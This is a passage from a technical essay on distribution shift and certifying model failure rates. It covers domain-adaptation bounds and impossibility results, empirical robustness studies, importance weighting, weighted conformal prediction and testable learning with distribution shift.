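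Training can also use a few target labels. Ben-David and colleagues analyse a learner that minimises a weighted average of its errors on source and target examples. The best weighting for their bound depends on the number of target labels. By Redko and colleagues' approximate formula, the source examples become useless once that number reaches the VC dimension divided by $A^2$, where $A$ is half the divergence plus λ plus the estimation error. For a VC dimension of 100 and an $A$ of 0.2, that takes 2,500 labels. Langford described the choice between using labels for training and keeping them for testing. If the same 2,500 labels were kept for testing and the model made no errors on them, they could certify a failure rate of at most 0.12%.

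### Similar inputs with opposite labels

Whether a model trained on one distribution works on another can depend on λ being small, even though this condition might look like a technicality that any reasonable problem satisfies. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example, which is easiest to picture as a street.

Suppose a street has 1,000 odd-numbered houses on one side and 1,000 even-numbered houses on the other, and a flood enters every odd-numbered house but no even-numbered one. An insurer has records only for the even side and wants to predict flooding on the odd side. Its model can use only the house number, and $H$ contains only threshold rules, each of which predicts flooding for all houses below some number. The even side is the source, where every label is 0 ("dry"), and the odd side is the target, where every label is 1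 ("flooded").

The divergence between the two sides of the street is very small for these rules. Two rules label a house differently exactly when it lies between their thresholds. Since odd and even numbers alternate, any stretch of the street contains as many odd houses as even ones, or one more of one kind. With $m$ houses on each side, the two rates of disagreement therefore differ by at most $1/m$, and the divergence is $2/m$, or 0.002.

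No threshold, however, works for both sides. The lowest number belongs to an odd house, so a threshold that correctly predicts flooding for $k$ odd houses, with $k$ at least 1, also predicts it wrongly for at least $k-1$ even ones. Its combined error is at least

$$\frac{m-k}{m} + \frac{k-1}{m} = 1 - \frac{1}{m}.$$

A threshold below the whole street has a combined error of 1. So λ is $1 - 1/m$, or 0.999. (The paper gives the divergence as ξ and λ as 1 − ξ, where ξ is the gap between neighbouring points. Counting the points gives the values here, and the argument is unaffected.)

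The rule "no house floods" fits all the insurer's records and is wrong about every house on the odd side. The bound allows for this because the source error of 0, half the divergence of 0.001 and λ of 0.999 add up to 1. An insurer who checked only that the inputs looked alike would have had no warning of these errors.

Including the side of the street in the model's input doesn't help either. If $H$ also contains the rule "odd houses flood", λ falls to zero because that rule is correct for every house. But it agrees with "no house floods" on every even house and disagrees on every odd one, so half the divergence rises to 1 and the total is still 100%.

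### What no learning method can guarantee

The insurer's method was crude, and a more sophisticated one might also have used the unlabelled house numbers on the odd side. Ben-David and colleagues prove that this can't help in general. Their theorems cover every learning method that receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples, in any number. The theorems hold even under covariate shift, meaning that the correct label for each input, or its probability, is the same in source and target. The street satisfies this condition because no house is on both sides.

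*A small λ is not enough, even under covariate shift.* Suppose that, within some set of inputs, the subsets that the classifiers in $H$ label 1 are nested, as they are for thresholds, and that there are more than two distinct subsets. Then for every $\epsilon > 0$ there are a labelled source distribution and an unlabelled target distribution on which every learning method can fail. For any method and any sample sizes, some labelling of the target satisfies covariate shift and makes λ at most $\epsilon$, yet gives the method a target error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

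*A small divergence is not enough.* Suppose the VC dimension of $H$ is much smaller than the number of possible inputs, as when the VC dimension is finite and there are infinitely many inputs. Then the same conclusion holds when the divergence, rather than λ, is at most $\epsilon$.

By the earlier bound, ordinary training on source data is enough when the divergence and λ are both small. The covariate shift assumption can't replace either condition, and it adds nothing when both hold.

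The street example illustrates the proof. In one possible world, all the odd houses flood, and in another, none do. The even houses are dry in both, so the insurer has the same data either way. Whatever rule the method produces, its error rates on the odd side in the two worlds add up to 100%, because each prediction is right in exactly one of them. Every rule therefore has an error rate of 50% or more in at least one world, so in at least one of the two worlds, the method produces a rule with that high an error rate at least half the time.

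This argument applies to certification too. An auditor with the insurer's data also can't tell the two worlds apart, so an upper bound that is reliable in both must be at least 50% for any model. One labelled house from the odd side would show which world is the real one.

These worst-case results show that a guarantee needs some further assumption, but they don't measure how often models fail when the data change in ordinary ways.

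### New photographs from the same source

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, the retest mentioned earlier, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried hard to avoid any change in the data. They took new photographs from Flickr, the site the original images came from, and kept to a similar range of upload dates. They gave paid workers the original labelling instructions, then sampled 10,000 of the images the workers approved.

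The best model scored 82.9% on the old test, with a 95% confidence interval from 82.5% to 83.2%, but only 72.2% on the new images. A user who trusted the old interval would have expected an error rate of at most 17.5%, but the rate on the new images was 27.8%. Recht and colleagues compared the overall loss in accuracy to about five years of progress in the field.

The better models stayed ahead, and each percentage point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. The retest therefore supports both halves of the 2020 claim. The models' learning from ImageNet carried over well enough to preserve their order, but a small mismatch between the two test sets was enough to invalidate the confidence interval.

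The new images seem to have been slightly harder. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest candidates, models scored almost exactly as they had on the original test set. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) traces part of the problem to how the team matched the difficulty of the images. They used selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that an image showed a given object. With only a few workers per image, this share is noisy, and some images are accepted because their measured share happens to be too high. Two image collections can therefore have matching measured shares but different true ones. If a careful attempt to copy a test set can fail in a way that is hard to notice, an ordinary test set probably differs from deployment by more.

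### Accuracy on and off the training distribution

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) asked whether this regularity holds for other changes in the data. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks, and plotted each model's target accuracy against its source accuracy. After they rescaled both axes to spread out the values near 0% and 100%, the models often lay almost exactly on a straight line. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in target accuracy that a straight line accounts for.

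| Source | Target | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | New photographs collected in the same way | 0.997 |
| ImageNet photographs | The 2019 retest | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 |
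| CIFAR-10 photographs | The same kind of photographs with random noise | 0.44 |

The HΔH-divergence bound doesn't imply these linear relationships between source and target accuracy. It limits how far target error can rise above source error, so it closely determines target accuracy only when the two errors are nearly equal. On many of these datasets, source accuracy predicted target accuracy even though the two were far apart.

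Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of how this can happen. Imagine that each of two classes forms a round cloud of points in a space with very many dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the centres of the clouds by α and their width by γ, and also moves the centres in a random direction. For a linear classifier, the accuracies then satisfy

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{target accuracy}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\, \Phi^{-1}(\text{source accuracy}),$$

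where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If α/γ is 0.7, an accuracy of 95% becomes about 87.5%, and 99% becomes about 95%. The relation depends on the direction of the shift having nothing to do with the classifier. If an adversary who knows the classifiers picks the direction, the relation can fail, which is a reason not to rely on such lines against people who are trying to cause failures.

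Training on more source data moved models up the line relating source accuracy to target accuracy. Networks trained on 1% to 80% of the CIFAR-10 training set fell on the same line as those trained on all of it, so more data improved target accuracy even though the source and target were no more similar than before. Learning the source task better can therefore improve performance on the target, as can training on more similar data.

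The positive relation between source and target accuracy also has clear exceptions. In Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue samples from breast cancer patients, the target is a hospital that contributed nothing to the training data. Models that were 95% accurate on the original hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports cases where higher source accuracy goes with lower target accuracy. One experiment used handwritten digits whose colour partly predicted the label, but less reliably in the target. Some training labels were also wrong. With few wrong labels, the relation stayed positive, but with many it reversed. In a similar experiment on satellite images, the positive relation returned when training stopped before the models had fitted the wrong labels.

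A developer could use a known line to predict how well a new model will do on the target. However, fitting the line requires earlier models' results on labelled target data, and the accuracy of the prediction depends on the new model lying on the same line.

### Models with equal test scores

Models with the same source accuracy on Camelyon17 can differ widely in accuracy on other data, and underspecification may explain why. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out source data. Because the test doesn't favor any of these models, arbitrary details of training determine which one the developer gets.

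D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin cancer model that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had already marked the suspicious spots. Misleading training data usually causes problems this way. The shortcut improves the source score, so every model trained to maximise that score should learn it. In an underspecified problem, a model without the shortcut would score just as well, but training may not produce that model.

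In one test for underspecification, researchers trained the image network ResNet-50 fifty times on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices made during training. All fifty models scored about 75.9% on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's score on the ordinary test gave little indication of its score on the corrupted images. A larger model, pretrained on a much bigger collection of photographs, varied less on pixelated images but more on images with altered contrast.

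On more natural photographs, the differences in accuracy were small. For ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions and settings, the standard deviation for ResNet-50 was only 0.2 points. This fits the straight lines that Miller and colleagues found for many natural shifts. Yet the models made different mistakes. On average, two of the models disagreed on 24.5% of ordinary ImageNet pictures and 50.9% of ObjectNet pictures of the same kinds of object. The HΔH-divergence is based on such differences between disagreement rates. The triangle inequalities also hold for more than two classes, so half the divergence here is at least 26 percentage points, for models that differ only in their random seeds.

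Medical models had the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a system that detects diabetic eye disease, changing only the random starting values for the final stage of training. The models' scores varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test. The new camera supplied only 287 pictures, against 3,712 in the ordinary test, but a comparison that allowed for this gave a p-value of 0.007. Two of the models gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar cameras, but their reliability clearly differed for the new one. A parallel experiment on skin conditions found signs of systematic variation for one of four skin types, with a p-value of 0.03. This is weak evidence because there were four comparisons, and D'Amour and colleagues call it exploratory.

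This is a measurable form of the inductive bias problem that Hubinger raised. All ten models could have equally good certificates for the familiar cameras, so the certificates wouldn't help a clinic with the new camera choose among them. A few hundred labelled pictures from the new camera might help the clinic choose.

### Large pretrained models

Most of these experiments used image classifiers from before 2021, each trained on one modest dataset. Developers now usually start from a model pretrained on a very large and varied dataset, so it is less clear what counts as unfamiliar data.

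Training on broad data seems to help, and similarity to the test set explains only part of the benefit. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images from the web and their captions, does unusually well on variants of ImageNet. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested whether this was because its training set already contained very similar pictures. The researchers removed the training images that were more similar to the test sets than ImageNet's own training images were, then trained new models on the rest. Performance barely fell, and the models still generalised much better than ImageNet-trained models with comparable scores. This is evidence against the claim that similarity alone makes failure rates low. The variety of the training data, or something else about them, must matter too.

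In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) found that a language model's training data matter much more than its design. They compared over 6,000 saved versions of models from different stages of training. For each one, they plotted the loss on general text, a measure of how badly the model predicts it, against the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. The points followed smooth curves. Changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially, while changing the model's size made almost no difference. Even replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, a very different architecture, had only a slight effect. The researchers suggest that common architectures may have very similar inductive biases.

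These are average losses, so they don't reassure us about individual answers. On one set of difficult science questions, Mamba's loss followed the expected curve although the model never did better than chance. Two models can also have the same average loss and fail on different questions, as the fifty copies of ResNet-50 did. The models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained themselves were also small, with about 420 million parameters.

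In *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure*, Bae, Yoo and Ahmed (2026) looked for signs of robustness in a model's weights, which would require no target data. Across 116 pretrained models for seven types of data, a single summary statistic only weakly predicted how the models ranked, because higher values went with more robustness in some kinds of model and less in others. When they chose a statistic for each kind separately, the chosen statistics put 92% of pairs of models in the right order. However, this figure comes from the same models they used to choose the statistics. Even a perfect ranking wouldn't show how often the best model fails.

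*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reviews evidence that large-scale pretraining has generally made models more robust, but that language models still have trouble with very long inputs and conversations of many turns. The paper found that activation probes, small classifiers that take a language model's internal states as input, also struggle in these settings. Long conversations are common in everyday use, and a developer who tested only short exchanges would miss these failures.

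### Broad training and narrow use

Language models are also trained on much of the web, while almost everyone uses them for something narrower. This reverses the usual shift, in which a model trained on narrow data is used on a wider range of inputs. An insurance company, for example, may want a model only to answer questions about claims. It will probably add fixed instructions, and it may also train the model further on its own documents or use the model's answers to train a cheaper one.

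Performance depends more on whether the training data cover the target distribution than on whether the two distributions match, so common measures of distance describe this situation badly. Suppose claims questions make up a thousandth of the training distribution, and the company's customers ask only claims questions, in exactly the same mix. The total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common, is then 0.999. Yet a thousandth of ten trillion words is ten billion words, which may be plenty to learn from. If a model were instead trained only on claims questions and used on the full distribution, the distance would be the same, but the model would presumably do terribly.

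Coverage still gives a very weak guarantee. If the target is a share $w$ of the source, then errors on the target alone contribute $w\,\varepsilon_T(h)$ to the source error, so

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \frac{\varepsilon_S(h)}{w}.$$

With a source error of 0.1% and a $w$ of one thousandth, the bound is 100%, so the model could get every claims question wrong and still have an average error of only 0.1% on the source data. The factor $1/w$, which statisticians call the importance weight, is how many times more common claims questions are in use than in training.

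## Covariate shift and two uses of the same weights

The insurance company could use importance weights to turn a general language-model test into a test on claims. It would count each claims question 1,000 times and ignore all the others. It could also weight the training examples the same way.

Both uses rest on one identity. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of an input $x$ in the data the developer has, and $q(x)$ its probability in deployment. Let $L(x)$ be anything worth averaging, such as 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. If $p(x)$ is positive wherever $q(x)$ is, then

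$$\mathbb{E}_q[L] = \sum_x q(x)\,L(x) = \sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,L(x) = \mathbb{E}_p[w L], \qquad w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

Failures also depend on the correct label $y$, so the full weight is $q(x,y)/p(x,y)$. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (Kouw and Loog, 2019) explains that under covariate shift the label probabilities cancel, leaving only the input ratio $q(x)/p(x)$. The developer can then estimate the weights without labels from deployment.

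In training, the developer looks for the model $f$ with the lowest weighted loss, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w(x_i)\,\ell(f(x_i), y_i)$. In testing, the developer keeps $f$ fixed and takes the weighted average of its failures. If the training and test sets come from one shuffled dataset, the weights are the same function in both cases. But in training they affect which model the developer gets, while in testing they affect only the estimate of how often that model fails.

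### When weighted training helps

Suppose a developer wants to predict a car's braking distance from its speed. The true distances are 5, 20 and 45 metres at 30, 60 and 90 km/h. These speeds make up 45%, 45% and 10% of the training data, but 10%, 45% and 45% of the deployment data, which comes from faster roads.

A straight line fitted by least squares predicts a distance that is 1.1 metres too short at 30 km/h, 2.1 metres too long at 60 and 4.7 metres too short at 90. Weighting the three speeds by 0.22, 1 and 4.5 swaps the errors at 30 and 90 and leaves the error at 60 unchanged, so the weighted line is better on fast roads. If the developer instead fits a multiple of the squared speed, the curve passes through all three points, with or without weights.

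*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) proved a general version of this. A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters gives the true relation between inputs and labels, as with the straight line. With enough data, the best weights for such a model are the ratios $q(x)/p(x)$. With a moderate amount of data, the best weights lie between these ratios and equal weights. For a well-specified model, equal weights are best. The true parameters give the lowest expected loss at every input, so any sufficiently varied mix of inputs leads to them. Weighting by the ratios also leads to them, but less efficiently, because it gives some examples very little influence and lets the noise in others count for more.

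Shimodaira compared unweighted training only with other weightings, in the limit of unlimited data. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extended the result to finite samples and to every possible learning method. They show that for a well-specified model trained without weights on $n$ source examples, the extra loss on the target is roughly proportional to

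$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(I_T I_S^{-1})}{n},$$

where the matrices $I_S$ and $I_T$ (the Fisher information) measure how much one source or target example reveals about the parameters. If source and target are the same, the trace is just the number of parameters. If each source example carries a tenth as much information about every parameter, the trace is ten times larger. No method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. For some misspecified models, by contrast, Ge and colleagues prove that weighted training is the optimal method.

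Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are flexible enough to be approximately well specified. That is plausible, but their theorem also requires the number of training examples to exceed a threshold that grows with the number of parameters, and many neural networks have more parameters than training examples.

### Networks that fit every training example

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested weighting on such networks. They trained one to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 pictures of each, and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights had a large effect on how often the network answered "dog". After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had all but disappeared. On an average test picture, 82% of 17 differently weighted versions agreed on the answer, compared with 78% of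 copies that differed only in their random seed. (The first figure is based on majority votes over nine seeds, which would hide some disagreement.)

A straight line has to trade errors at one speed against errors at another, and weights affect which errors it reduces. A network that already classifies every training example correctly doesn't face that tradeoff. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, further training of a simple linear classifier moves its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of both classes. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain that weights don't change where the boundary ends up, because giving an example a weight of 3 is like adding two more copies of it in the same place. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep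 learning*, gave a formal theory of Byrd and Lipton's finding.

Wang and colleagues blame cross-entropy, because it falls exponentially as the model becomes more confident. When they replaced it with a loss that falls more slowly, the weights kept their effect, and test accuracy was up to 9% higher than with weighted cross-entropy. But cross-entropy can't be the whole explanation. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove a similar result for squared error, in linear models with more parameters than examples and in very wide networks. Their proof also covers methods that adjust the weights during training, for example by repeatedly raising the weight of the group with the highest loss. A penalty on large parameters makes a difference only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data.

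These results describe the end of long training, but developers often stop much earlier. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. People usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes, but the most heavily weighted versions took over 100 to settle, so weights may well have a substantial effect in ordinary fine-tuning. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) show how this works on a small scale in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*. They trained a network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, it told the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only at step 183. With weights, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, training reaches the same end point either way, and the weights change only the order in which the distinctions are learned.

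Weights also keep their effect when the model can't fit everything. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied a common shortcut in which the developer retrains only the last layer of a large network. They wanted the lowest error on whichever of two classes does worse. If the rarer class has a share $\pi$ of the data and there are δ parameters per example, the best weight for the rarer class in their simplified model is

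$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} + \left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi - \delta}.$$

The first term is the usual weight. When a class makes up 20% of the examples and the model has one parameter for every five examples, the usual weight is 4 but the best is 7. If δ is more than twice π, no weight makes the two error rates equal. Wang and colleagues also found that larger weights can help. In their simulations, the cube of the usual weight worked best, so a class ten times rarer got a weight of 1,000.

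In training, the best weight depends on the model, the loss and how long training lasts. It may be far from $q(x)/p(x)$, so a developer can treat it as a hyperparameter. In testing, the weight must equal the true ratio $q(x)/p(x)$ for the identity to hold.

### Correcting the failure rate

Suppose a test takes 90% of its cases from group A and 10% from group B, while deployment is half and half. The model fails on 1% of cases in A and 20% in B. On average, the raw test gives a failure rate of

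$$0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 2.9\%,$$

but the rate in deployment is

$$0.5 \times 1\% + 0.5 \times 20\% = 10.5\%.$$

With 1,000 tests and 29 failures, the exact binomial formula would give an upper bound of about 3.9%, far below the true rate. Each case in A has an importance weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each case in B has a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. Weighting the failures this way gives an estimated failure rate of 10.5%.

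A better training method wouldn't have removed the need for this correction. If the cases in B were so ambiguous that no model could fail on fewer than 20% of them, the developer would have the best possible model, properly trained without weights, and the raw test rate would still be wrong by 7.6 percentage points. In general, the deployment rate minus the raw rate equals the covariance, over the test distribution, between a case's weight and whether the model fails on it. The raw rate is right only when failures are no more common among the cases that deployment makes more frequent.

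The raw test can also lead to choosing the wrong model. A second model that fails on 4% of cases in both groups has a higher failure rate than the first on the raw test (4% against 2.9%) but a much lower one in deployment (4% against 10.5%).

### Effective sample size

Weighting removes the bias but makes the estimate noisier. Here half of the weighted average depends on only 100 cases from group B. A common rule of thumb, which Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, describe as a heuristic, gives the effective sample size:

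$$\hat n = \frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}.$$

For the 900 cases in A and 100 in B, the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares to about 2,778, so

$$\hat n = \frac{1{,}000^2}{2{,}778} \approx 360.$$

The insurance company would lose far more. A general test of 10,000 questions would contain about ten claims questions, so the effective sample size would be about ten.

The formula uses only the weights and does not account for where the failures are. It is too optimistic in this example because most of the failures are in B, where the weights are largest. The weighted failure rate has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, which is what the tester would get from about 190 cases drawn directly from deployment.

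The binomial bound doesn't apply to a weighted average, but with two groups, the tester can bound each failure rate separately and combine the bounds. If each bound has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the upper bound is 1.9% for A, with 9 failures in 900 cases, and 29.2% for B, with 20 in 100. The bound for deployment is their average, about 15.5%. If the tester had instead drawn all 1,000 cases from deployment and found 105 failures, the bound would have been about 12.2%.

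### Weighted conformal prediction

Tibshirani and colleagues applied the same weights to conformal prediction. In the ordinary method, the new case is equally likely to have any rank among the $n+1$ scores. Under covariate shift, this is no longer true. If someone knew all $n+1$ cases but not which one came from deployment, the probability that it was any particular case would be proportional to that case's weight. So each calibration score gets a share

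$$p_i = \frac{w(X_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^n w(X_j) + w(x)}$$

of the total, where $x$ is the new input. The remaining share belongs to the new case, whose score nobody knows yet, and the method treats that score as infinite. The margin $\hat q$ is the smallest score at which the shares, added up from the lowest score, reach 90%. The resulting set contains the right answer at least 90% of the time.

When the calibration data are too sparse, the interval becomes very wide. For example, with nine calibration cases from A and one from B, a new case from B would hold a third of the total weight. The calibration cases would hold the other two thirds, which is less than the required 90%, so the interval would be infinitely wide.

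Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on NASA measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. They resampled the data to create a shift, so they knew the exact weights. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary 90% intervals contained the true value 90.2% of the time without the shift, but only 82.2% of the time with it. Weighting raised coverage to 90.8%, although coverage varied more from split to split because the effective sample size was smaller.

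### When nobody knows how the data have changed

To use these weights, a developer has to know how the inputs have changed. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, asked how much coverage conformal prediction can lose when the change is unknown. Their weights $w_i$ are numbers between 0 and 1 that the developer fixes in advance, for instance by giving older cases less weight. Let $Z$ be the whole sequence of calibration cases followed by the new case, and let $Z^i$ be the same sequence with the new case and the $i$-th case swapped. Then

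$$\text{loss of coverage} \;\le\; \frac{\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\, d_{TV}(Z, Z^i)}{1 + \sum_{i=1}^n w_i},$$

where $d_{TV}$ is the total variation distance. If the cases are exchangeable, every distance is zero and no coverage is lost. If the cases are independent, each distance is at most $2d_i - d_i^2$, where $d_i$ is the distance between the distributions of the $i$-th case and the new one.

For example, suppose a developer records one case a day for 1,000 days, and the distribution moves by up to 0.001 per day. With equal weights, the bound allows a loss of 67 percentage points, so it is useless for a 90% target. If each case instead gets 95% of the weight of the next day's case, the possible loss falls to about 4 points, but the effective sample size falls to only 39.

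On Australian electricity data, Barber and colleagues found a long period in which the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below 90%, while the coverage of their weighted version stayed close to 90%. Their method also keeps its full guarantee if the data are exchangeable. The method of Tibshirani and colleagues has no such guarantee if its weights correct for a shift that didn't happen.

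A tighter form of the bound compares only the prediction errors before and after the swap. Suppose a hospital's new scanner prints a logo in the corner of every image. The old and new images are completely distinguishable, but if the model ignores the logo, its errors have the same distribution as before and coverage does not fall.

Still, no one can calculate the bound without knowing how far deployment has moved, so it is not a certificate. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that anyone using their method implicitly assumes that the weighted sum of distances is small.

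### Where weighting breaks down

*A group is missing from the test.* Suppose 5% of deployment cases come from a group C that never appears in the test, and the rest are split evenly between A and B. Computing a weight for C would require dividing by zero. Even if we knew the failure rates for A and B exactly, the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 10% to 15%. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, note that such gaps are typical of high-dimensional problems in modern machine learning. The odd side of the flooded street was an extreme case, because none of its houses appeared in the insurer's records.

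The developer can check for such gaps by averaging the weights over the test set. Correct weights should average about 1, but here they would average 0.95. Many people rescale their weights to average exactly 1, which hides the problem.

A group that is merely rare can cause just as much trouble. If C makes up one in 2,000 test cases and a tenth of deployment, its weight is 200. A sample of 1,000 test cases has a 61% chance of containing none from C. All the observed weights would then be about 0.9, and the formula would give an effective sample size of 1,000, while the value calculated from the true distributions is about 48.

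*The weights are wrong.* If the developer thinks that B makes up 30% of deployment when it makes up half, the weighted failure rate is 6.7% instead of 10.5%. With more complicated inputs, the developer has to estimate the weights from unlabelled examples. They can estimate $p$ and $q$ separately and divide, but according to *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift*, this tends to perform poorly because estimating a density is itself hard. They can also train a classifier on equal numbers of test and deployment inputs to tell the two apart. If it assigns an input probability $g$ of coming from deployment, the input's weight is $g/(1-g)$. Small errors matter a lot when $g$ is close to 1, since a probability of 99% gives a weight of 99 and 99.9% gives 999.

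*There are too many dimensions.* Kouw and Loog report a 2010 result by Cortes and colleagues that links the error of weighted estimates to the average squared weight, $\mathbb{E}_p[w^2]$. A weighted classifier converges only if this average is finite, and even a finite average can be very large. For large samples, the effective sample size is about $n/\mathbb{E}_p[w^2]$. Suppose each input consists of independent, normally distributed measurements, and deployment shifts the mean of each by half a standard deviation. Each measurement then multiplies the average squared weight by $e^{0.25}$, or about 1.28. With one measurement, 1,000 tests have an effective sample size of about 780. With 20 measurements, it falls to about seven. With 100, the tester would need about 70 billion tests to match one test drawn from deployment.

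Language-model prompts can differ in far more than 100 ways. A developer could instead sort them into a few categories, by topic and length for example, and weight only the categories. This keeps the weights manageable, but it assumes that the failure rate within each category is the same in deployment as in the test. If the long legal questions in deployment are harder than those in the test, the weighted failure rate will be too low.

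*The correct labels change.* Suppose a new rule changes which answers count as correct, raising the model's failure rate in group A from 1% to 10%. The deployment failure rate is now 15%, but the weighted test still gives 10.5% because its labels follow the old rule. To correct for this, the developer would need the full ratio $q(x,y)/p(x,y)$, and Kouw and Loog point out that estimating it takes labelled data from both distributions. With enough labelled deployment cases, the developer could count the failures instead.

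A change in the labels is easier to handle when only their frequencies change. In winter, a larger share of a hospital's patients may have pneumonia, even though pneumonia looks the same on a scan as it did in summer. The right weight then depends only on the patient's true diagnosis, and equals the frequency of that diagnosis in deployment divided by its frequency in the test. The hospital can estimate the winter frequency without winter labels, using the model's error rates on summer patients and how often the model diagnoses pneumonia in winter.

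## Guarantees when deployment data have no labels

The proof that a certificate doesn't depend on the training data assumed that someone could tell which answers were failures, which isn't always possible. For example, a platform that filters private messages may have to train on public ones because privacy rules stop its staff from reading and labelling private ones. A random sample of private messages is exchangeable with the others, but the developer can't count failures in it without labels. Any bound on the failure rate must then come from the training labels and an assumption that connects them to deployment. The safety guarantee therefore depends partly on the relation between training and deployment data, which Shah's slogan assigns to capabilities.

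### A certificate from a gap between labels

The assumption can be much weaker than similarity. Suppose a factory measures each machine's vibration on a scale from 0 to 1, and a machine is faulty if its reading is above an unknown threshold. In the training data, the highest reading from a healthy machine is 0.48 and the lowest from a faulty one is 0.53, so the true threshold lies between them. The developer sets the model's threshold at 0.50 and runs the model on 10,000 unlabelled readings from a new factory, of which only 40 fall between 0.48 and 0.53.

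On the other 9,960 readings, every threshold that fits the training labels gives the same answer as the model. So the model's error rate on all 10,000 readings is at most 0.4%, although nobody has checked any of them. For further readings from the same plant, the exact binomial formula gives an upper bound of about 0.52% on the chance that a reading falls in the gap, and therefore on the error rate.

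The bound holds for any distribution of readings, even if nearly all the new machines read above 0.9, where the training data had almost nothing. But it requires one threshold to be correct for both datasets. Suppose the new machines are a lighter type that is faulty above 0.30, and 3,000 of the readings lie between 0.30 and 0.48. The model then misses at least 3,000 faults, an error rate of at least 30%. The developer would see the same data as before, so they would still report 0.4%.

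The insurer on the flooded street could make this mistake too. The dry houses on the even side rule out every threshold rule that predicts flooding beyond house number 1. The remaining rules disagree about only one in 1,000 odd houses, so the insurer would report an error rate of at most 0.1% when the true rate was 100%.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole dataset

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, made this kind of reasoning into a general framework, usually called TDS learning. A learner receives labelled training examples and unlabelled deployment inputs. It either rejects the deployment data as a whole or accepts them and returns a classifier. In the simplest version, one rule from a stated class $C$ labels both datasets correctly, and the learner must meet two conditions, each with probability at least $1-\delta$:

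- *Soundness.* If the learner accepts, the classifier's error rate in deployment is at most $\epsilon$.
- *Completeness.* If the deployment inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, the learner accepts.

Soundness must hold for every distribution of deployment inputs. Only completeness depends on similarity, and it rules out a learner that avoids errors by rejecting everything. A change in the inputs can therefore leave the developer without a certificate, but it can't make an accepted certificate unreliable. A change in the labelling rule can make one unreliable without showing up in the unlabelled data.

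Counting the inputs on which the remaining rules disagree works well for thresholds but can fail when inputs have many dimensions. Suppose each input consists of $d$ independent Gaussian measurements and the true rule is a halfspace, which answers "yes" on one side of a flat boundary. If the boundary is $\sqrt{d}$ from the centre, almost all the training examples have the same label, so the learner can infer very little about the boundary's direction. Roughly half of all ordinary inputs then lie beyond at least one boundary that fits the training examples. The learner would therefore have to reject even when nothing had changed, unless its training set was exponentially large in $d$.

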